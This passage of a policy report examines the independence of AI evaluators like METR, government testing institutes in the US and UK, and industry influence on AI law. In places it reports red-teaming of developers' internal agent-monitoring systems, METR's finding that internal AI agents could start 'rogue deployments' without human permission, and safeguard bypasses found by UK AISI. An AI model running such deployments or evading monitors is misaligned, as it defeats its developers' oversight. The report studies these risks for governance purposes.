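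That interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but they said 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. They were more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

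Access to internal data mattered here. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could have argued that Anthropic had made a single jump with its Mythos model and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models made that explanation much less plausible. They also raised the estimate to 1.9 times, from the roughly 1.7 times in an earlier Anthropic system card.

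### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose any removals and say whether the missing material mattered to the findings. The assessment states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a developer can achieve with the same computing power), and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

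Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. According to an Associated Press report that Brinsa relays, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The reason is plausible, since a recipe for faster AI research would be both commercially valuable and dangerous to spread. But Anthropic would have the same reason to redact a passage that was also embarrassing, and readers can't tell whether a redacted passage was. METR (2025) reviewed the redactions in a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk that models would sabotage their developers' work, and found them justified on balance. But in November 2026 it relayed Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them, and warned that the public had to rely on its judgement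 more than would be ideal.

Relying on an evaluator's judgement is riskier because AI evaluation, unlike accounting, has no settled methods. METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), worries that people are talking about auditing and verification before the science is ready. Much of the redacted evidence in the November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers might have chosen different ones.

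METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. It is impossible to tell from this whether the figures would have looked bad. But Anthropic publicly argues that it must stay at the frontier to do safety research, so it should expect people to ask how much of that research it does. No outsider has verified the answer.

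Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought the report was worth accepting them. He also endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material. Legislators could then read evidence that Anthropic would not want its rivals to have, although whether it stayed secret would depend on how carefully the legislators handled it.

### METR's criticism of the risk reports

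METR used the same access to review the regular Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes under its safety policy. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and it said this was more likely too high than too low, but also that it might plausibly have passed twofold overall.

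METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97. A public statement that the figure was below two could be accurate but misleading, because few readers would guess how close to two it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

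Five days after METR's criticism, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The criticism may have hastened that statement, but Anthropic's staff could see the same measurements rising, so the company might have reached the same decision without METR.

METR had been harsher in May, when it reviewed the corresponding part of the February report. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model in question was released. It published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what had changed. Three months later, Anthropic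 gave METR more access than before. This is good evidence that an evaluator can publicly criticise Anthropic's reasoning and be invited back.

### Working inside the company

In a conventional test before release, an evaluator might have a few weeks with a nearly finished model. They can give it difficult tasks and record what it does. They usually can't see what it does for the company's own staff, whether it misbehaved during training, or how well the systems that monitor it work.

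An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can investigate these questions directly. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese editor 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that their permissions are close to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors and that the company has no veto over their published risk analysis. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

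METR had already tried this on a smaller scale. In March 2026 it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which it carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. Customers could not have found these flaws because the monitoring systems are not part of any product.

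These findings are the best argument against evaluators keeping their distance from AI companies. A fully independent researcher with only a public account could publish anything about these systems but would know almost nothing about them. Refusing to cooperate would not have given METR better terms, because Anthropic and OpenAI had no legal obligation to give it access.

Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, notes that the arrangement raises questions about independence. Evaluators who share an office with a company's researchers may come to like them or want to join them. One member of the team behind the November assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The refusal is reassuring in this case, but De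 Chiara and Schwarz's economic theory of capture would predict an effect from the mere prospect of an offer.

METR has to hire people who understand frontier research well enough to challenge it. Beth Barnes, its founder, says this means competing directly with the developers for staff, which is part of why METR needs to pay well. This competition also means that many of METR's best employees could leave for a developer whenever they liked. Some staff have moved the other way, including Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in 2025 and now works at METR.

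Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is a less obvious choice because it agreed in December 2025 to train about 30,000 staff on Claude and help businesses adopt it. Accenture is large enough to survive losing that business, but it has a commercial reason to want Anthropic's models to look trustworthy.

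Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, whose head of policy, Irene Solaiman, emphasises expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Tests are difficult for others to repeat when only one team has access.

### Redactions and self-restraint

The companies' power over METR's publications has varied from one project to the next:

| Project | What METR could see | What the company could do |
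|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | The model before release, its reasoning and some background information | Approve or redact the report |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Strongest internal models, their raw reasoning and other private information | Leave silently or redact its own information, but not veto the report |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Veto or redact the review |
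| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Redact private information, though METR could disclose this |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Most of what the company's own risk assessors can see | Redact some findings, but not veto the risk analysis |

A company with the right to veto or redact a report may not use it to change the findings. METR's Sato listed the material removed from the GPT-5 report, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said none of it affected the conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic redacted nothing. They made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new terms and expected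 different terms in future.

The 2026 pilot provides the clearest evidence that dependence on AI companies altered what METR published. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR described how its need for good relationships with the companies had affected the project.

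METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. It set a high bar for challenging redactions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note in the text. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Careful researchers would often cut such a claim anyway, but METR listed these omissions as effects of its relationships with the companies, so it evidently didn't regard all of them as ordinary editing.

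Companies' ability to leave silently may matter more than the missing sentences. If five companies had joined and one had left because its results looked bad, the public would have seen a report on the other four without learning that a fifth had taken part. There is no sign that this happened, but the agreement was designed to leave no sign if a company withdrew.

METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no known case of a developer making it reverse one. However, nearly all the evidence for this comes from METR itself. Its own rules sort private information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restrictive level, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer they are working with (METR, 2026). This protects the companies' secrets but leaves few people able to notice if a report has become too lenient toward a developer.

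Government testers have many of the same access problems. An industry-wide fund, or an outside body that assigned auditors, could reduce a developer's influence over any one evaluator.

### What companies and universities study

METR and Apollo focus on severe risks such as loss of control. Other researchers could study how AI affects patients, borrowers or voters, but they need information about how people use it. Ilan Strauss, Isobel Moure, Tim O'Reilly and Sruly Rosenblat investigated who was doing this work in a 2025 study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and found that 1,178, about one in eight, dealt with safety and reliability.

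The study covered papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities with strong AI departments. It sorted the papers by subject and compared work on problems that developers address before deployment with work on problems that appear in use. Corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and focused less on deployment issues such as bias. The study also found large gaps in research on medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasive or addictive features, false answers and copyright.

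Commercial interest could explain this pattern. Better alignment makes a product more useful, whereas a paper showing that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice could help someone sue the company. But corporate researchers may think that controlling powerful models is more important. The study can't separate these motives. The universities had gaps too, and companies' fear of lawsuits is unlikely to be the only reason for those.

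Counting papers has other limits. It gives minor and influential papers equal weight, and joint papers blur the line between companies and universities. It also misses research that companies never publish. Developers probably know far more about harm to their users than they publish, since they hold the records of conversations. The study therefore recommends giving outside researchers more access to data on how AI behaves in use, which seems sensible whatever the reason for the gap.

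The evidence that companies have influenced their own researchers' papers is more direct. In December 2020 Reuters reported that a Google manager had told researchers writing about recommendation systems to take care to "strike a positive tone". Researchers working on another paper softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to. That month Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation.

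Five years later, Wired reported that Cunningham, the economist now at METR, had told colleagues before leaving OpenAI that its economics team was under pressure to act as an advocate for the company. OpenAI disputed that its research had become less open. Wired's report is weaker evidence than the Google Translate case, which involved a specific change to a paper at Google's request.

### Jobs and grants

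Universities also find it hard to keep people who could check the companies' work. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 21 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004, and almost 70 per cent in 2020. In the United States and Canada, 71 per cent went into industry in 2022 and 20 per cent into academia, according to Stanford's AI Index. Salaries are only part of the reason. The same *Science* paper found that industry's models in 2021 were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, so a researcher who wanted to study the most powerful systems often had to join a company that built them.

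Technology companies also fund AI researchers who stay at universities. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at 135 AI professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley around 2020. They could determine the funding history of 83, of whom 48, or 58 per cent, had received support from a large technology company. The figure predates ChatGPT and covers only four prominent universities.

Newer partnerships supply computing power as well as cash. In March 2025 OpenAI launched NextGenAI, a consortium of 15 institutions including Harvard, MIT and Oxford, with $50 million in grants, computing funds and access to its models. That averages about $3.3 million each, which is small for a major university but large for a research group that can't otherwise afford the computing. Most of the projects use AI for research in other fields, such as medicine, so the programme is not an attempt to buy favourable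 safety findings. But a university could still become reluctant to offend a company that many of its departments rely on.

Individual researchers can also have close ties to AI companies. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, also heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. His role gives the committee expertise, but a junior researcher in his department who wanted to criticise OpenAI might wonder how he would react.

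Evidence from medicine suggests that company funding can bias research. A 2017 Cochrane review, which combined many earlier studies, found that industry-sponsored drug and device research reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other research did. This comparison was possible because medicine has thousands of trials, many of which measure similar outcomes. AI safety has no comparable body of research, so the evidence about university research mostly shows dependence on companies rather than biased findings. A systematic comparison of funded and unfunded findings would be needed to show whether AI research has the same bias.

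### Account bans and safe harbours

Researchers who take no company money still need accounts to test closed models. Developers' terms commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, which researchers must try to do to test them. Such testing can look the same as an attack to the developer, which would be negligent to ignore it. But if the developer closes the account, the researcher may lose months of work.

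Reid Southen, a film artist, found that Midjourney's image generator would produce close copies of scenes from films. The company suspended his account and then others he opened to continue testing. Lawsuits are a more serious threat. In 2023 the social network X, now under the same ownership as xAI, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over research that X blamed for driving away advertisers. A judge dismissed the case the following year, concluding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. The research was about social media, but a small AI research group could likewise conclude that publishing critical findings risks legal costs, even if a court dismisses the suit.

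It is hard to measure how much research such threats prevent, because tests that are never run leave no record. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and more than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow rules for protecting privacy and reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts for that work. An independent body, such as a university, could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

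Several developers promise some protection, mostly for people looking for security flaws. Longpre and his co-authors objected that Anthropic and Meta reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. A company with that right could withdraw the protection when a finding embarrassed it, so researchers would still have reason to be cautious.

A safe harbour would let researchers investigate without being chosen by the developer and publish without its permission, although they would still have only a customer's access. It could also help criminals posing as researchers, so advance approval and disclosure rules matter. The disclosure rules would have to set a deadline after which researchers could publish, or a developer could suppress a finding by never fixing the flaw.

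In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt AI safety testing from the federal ban on breaking digital locks. It concluded that researchers' difficulties came mostly from AI companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not have changed.

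## Have government testing institutes remained independent and able to do their work?

A government testing institute doesn't need grants from developers, and its staff can use classified intelligence that METR may never see. Britain and the United States each announced one in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit. A year later, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published the results.

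Both governments have since renamed their institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, when ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and would not work on bias or free speech. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI.

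| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Staff | Very small, with recent departures and no permanent director | More than 100 technical staff |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Access before release | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
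| Publication | Had stopped by August 2026 | Continues |

### A centre without a director

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In six months, METR raised about seven times CAISI's annual budget.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reports that nobody gave a reason for the resignation. The head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been acting director since Fall left.

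In September 2025 the centre published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By August 2026 it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. Officials may have wanted to keep findings about hacking secret, or the centre may have lacked a director with the authority to publish. Somebody may also have wanted to spare the companies embarrassment, but there is no direct evidence of that.

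CAISSI's staff have also moved closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the AP about a looser arrangement, in which the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

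Some people welcome this, because a centre that works with the president's advisers might get more money and more attention for its warnings than an obscure unit of the Commerce Department would. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. No altered finding has come to light, though one would be hard to spot while the centre publishes nothing. If the centre still published, its staff could gain influence while giving outsiders less reason to wonder what they had left out.

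At present an administration can rename the centre or change its purpose on its own, but Congress could make the centre more secure. In June a House committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish it in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The administration's own choices explain most of the centre's decline. It fired the first director, changed the reporting lines and has left the director's post empty. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that industry deprived it of resources, although OpenAI may prefer one friendly federal tester to several demanding ones elsewhere.

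### Executive Order 14409

The administration has meanwhile built another route to early access, mostly through its security agencies. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had been due to sign a more ambitious draft on 21 May but rejected it a few hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks objected.

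A withdrawn draft followed by a weaker order is better evidence of influence than exists for most lobbying. But Sacks is both a technology investor and a longtime opponent of AI regulation, so even if the report is right, it doesn't show that he acted for commercial reasons.

The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

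1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop classified benchmarks that measure a model's hacking abilities, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models pass the threshold and designates them "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for a decision while a model is still in development.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it.
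4. The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. They might include companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model when it likes. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licence or any other compulsory approval.

This process is weaker than a 30-day safety review in three ways. Thirty days is the maximum and there is no minimum, so a developer that allowed two days would still comply. The period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The process also covers only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model for it.

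CAISI has a role in the resulting tests, but the order gives it little authority. The lead agencies must consult NIST, among other bodies, when they design the process, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult NIST before designating a model.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, identifies other gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. The government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had similar problems. They didn't require anyone to publish results, and they left out other frontier developers.

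The same briefing mentions in passing that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. So although the order can't stop a release, officials have found other ways to restrict a model. Developers deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme presumably know this.

### The NSA as examiner

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside the process has enough access to notice.

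The NSA owns no shares in AI developers and doesn't need work from them, so its conflict of interest is different from METR's. The agency spies on foreign computer systems and protects American ones, and a model that is good at finding software flaws would help with both. Its staff therefore have a reason to want early access whether or not the tests make anyone safer.

Liu proposes having research centres under long-term government contracts, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the benchmarks. These centres have secure facilities and wouldn't depend on developers for money. They would still depend on the Pentagon, so they would probably be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

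The choice of trusted partners also matters, because a bank with early access to the strongest model can repair its systems before criminals get the same tool, and might also gain an advantage over other banks. The order has no criteria for choosing partners. Liu wants NIST to publish some, which would at least let a rejected company ask why.

### The unpublished framework

Officials completed the testing framework by the order's 1 August deadline, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their hacking incidents. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that a White House official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report results. Constantin (2026) adds in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would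 start using it.

The White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy had by then sued to obtain it, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). The government responded with 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) found nearly everything of substance blacked out. He learned little more than that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer had been involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy has continued its lawsuit.

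There are good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to pass them, and a detailed list of what the NSA looks for might help an attacker. But these reasons don't apply to the procedural rules, such as how long testers get and what happens after a bad result. The administration invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the tests, so the companies may know more about the terms of their oversight than Congress or the public.

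### Britain's agreements with developers

UK AISI has more money and continuity, but it also depends on developers' willingness to give it access. Leading developers agreed at the 2023 summit that governments should be able to test their models. In April 2024, Politico reported that some had still not given the institute access before release. Access later improved, and the institute now tests many leading models before they are released.

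With that access, the institute has done useful work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but that some safeguards had become much harder to defeat. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general method of getting one model to help with biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Because the institute reports both flaws and improvements, it is hard to dismiss as either captured or hostile.

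British ministers also want investment and AI for public services from the companies whose models the institute tests. On the day they renamed the institute, they announced a partnership with Anthropic, mainly to explore using its Claude models in public services. In July 2025 they signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered possible investment in British data centres, the use of its models across government, and sharing technical information with UK AISI. An agreement with Google DeepMind that December covered both an automated laboratory in Britain and joint safety research at the institute. None of these agreements legally requires a developer to hand over a model.

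Putting business and testing in the same agreement could help the institute, because a company that hopes to sell software to the National Health Service has a reason to stay on good terms with the government's testers. Such an agreement could also make ministers reluctant to let the institute embarrass a company they are asking to build a data centre. There is no public example of ministers suppressing a result for this reason, but they would have the opportunity because the institute is part of a government department.

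UK AISI also leads the Alignment Project, a research grant fund whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The fund pays outside researchers, not the staff who test models, so the conflict of interest is fairly mild. If a developer withdrew its support, some academics would have less funding, but the institute's laboratory would not close.

### Which government tests first

For a while, the two institutes worked as partners. In April 2024 they signed an agreement to develop tests together, which led to their joint work on Claude and o1. But in September 2026, the US government asked to test new models first.

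An institute that tests second gets less time because developers are in a hurry. If a company sets aside six weeks for outside testing and American officials use 30 days before anyone else can begin, the British have 12 days left. The company could run both sets of tests at once or delay the release, but it has no legal duty to do either. It also has far more to fear from annoying the American government than the British one, since it almost certainly has more staff, data centres and government customers in the United States.

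UK AISI, the institute that still publishes, could then end up with the least time to test models, even if nobody interfered with its findings. The American request has a reasonable basis, because a model with dangerous hacking abilities could threaten American networks on the day it leaks, and most of the leading developers are American.

### Governments as customers and promoters

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and Meta has let the US military use its Llama models since 2024. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar, and Google undercut them at 47 cents.

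These sums are small enough that a developer could easily afford to lose such a contract. Anthropic's two-year agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15 per cent of its annual revenue at the rate it reached in the third quarter of 2026. Developers are attracted more by future sales, and by the prospect that the Pentagon's trust in a product may reassure private customers.

Governments also promote the industry. On his second day back in office, Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. The investors were to supply the money, but Trump has some interest in the project's success because he celebrated it publicly. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House describes a race that "we intend to win" and lists orders to speed up permits for data centres and to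 export American AI.

The Commerce Department houses CAISSI, which tests AI models. It is also setting up the main national gateway for exporting American AI, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). If CAISSI found a leading model unsafe, the department's export work would become harder. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

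### The Pentagon against Anthropic

A government that buys AI may also want fewer restrictions than the developer does. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's models since 2024. The company's contracts allowed many uses, including offensive hacking, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

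Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump announced his ban on federal use of Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

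Hegseth used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government had dropped its main argument, that Anthropic could tamper with its models after the Pentagon installed them. That left only the claim that officials could no longer trust the company. Lin didn't believe they really saw it as a saboteur, because Hegseth had threatened days earlier to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and his department had kept negotiating with it after the ban. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and blocked both Trump's ban and the boycott by contractors.

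On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the designation under a broader 2018 law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it doesn't work when needed. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude to shape its behavior, and the majority held that the company's good intentions were irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

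Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists manipulation alongside acts such as sabotage, she took the term to cover only deceitful conduct. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier to refuse the Pentagon's demands would face the same threat.

Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier which keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty during an operation. This is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude in non-military work.

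On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November, and the designation under the 2018 law stands until a court decides otherwise. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

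### Pressure from politicians

The dispute doesn't fit the usual theory of capture, because the government tried to make Anthropic remove limits that the company considered necessary for safety. Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

Anthropic's rivals could gain from its exclusion, but there is little sign that they asked for it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, and from TechNet and three other technology trade groups. A company might welcome a competitor's lost contract and still not want the government to have the power to exclude companies, since it could be next.

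An independent tester also needs protection from political pressure. A rule that CAISSI may take no money from developers would not stop a president from demanding a harsh report on a company he dislikes, or a gentle one on a company whose data centres he has praised. Trump has called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". If CAISSI published a damaging finding about Claude, many readers would wonder whether he had wanted it, even if its staff had done excellent work. They would have similar doubts about a favourable report on a company in better standing with him.

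It could also affect how much developers tell the testers. A company that lets officials examine an unreleased model has to answer awkward questions about how it trained the model and where its safeguards fail. It may share less if it thinks its answers could end up in a memo about whether it can be trusted. It may also feel unable to refuse access, in which case the scheme is not really voluntary. Anthropic has reason to worry about both, yet when Lin ruled in August, the company and the government were still discussing how to use its Mythos model in sensitive work, evidently because each needs the other.

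## Has industry lobbying changed AI legislation?

A law could give an overseer powers that CAISI and UK AISI lack, such as the right to demand an unreleased model, so companies have good reason to influence bills while legislators are still writing them. Comparing a bill's drafts with what companies asked for between them can help show whether lobbying worked, although legislators may have had their own reasons for a change.

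### California's two bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. By that summer, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

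Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill only if Wiener changed it. The company wanted the state to hold developers liable for actual catastrophes instead of penalising them beforehand for poor precautions, and it objected to a proposed agency, the Frontier Model Division. In August a legislative committee removed the agency and much of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Wiener said the amendments "addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry".

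The evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill is very strong. The company requested changes in a letter, the text changed to meet several of those requests, and the bill's sponsor named the company. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Several prominent politicians, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill, so the pressure for a veto did not come only from companies.

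But exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill that singles out the largest models by the computing used to train them. The focus on size can't have been a decisive objection, then. The stronger duties had disappeared:

| | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53 draft, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | No |
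| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Published safety policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

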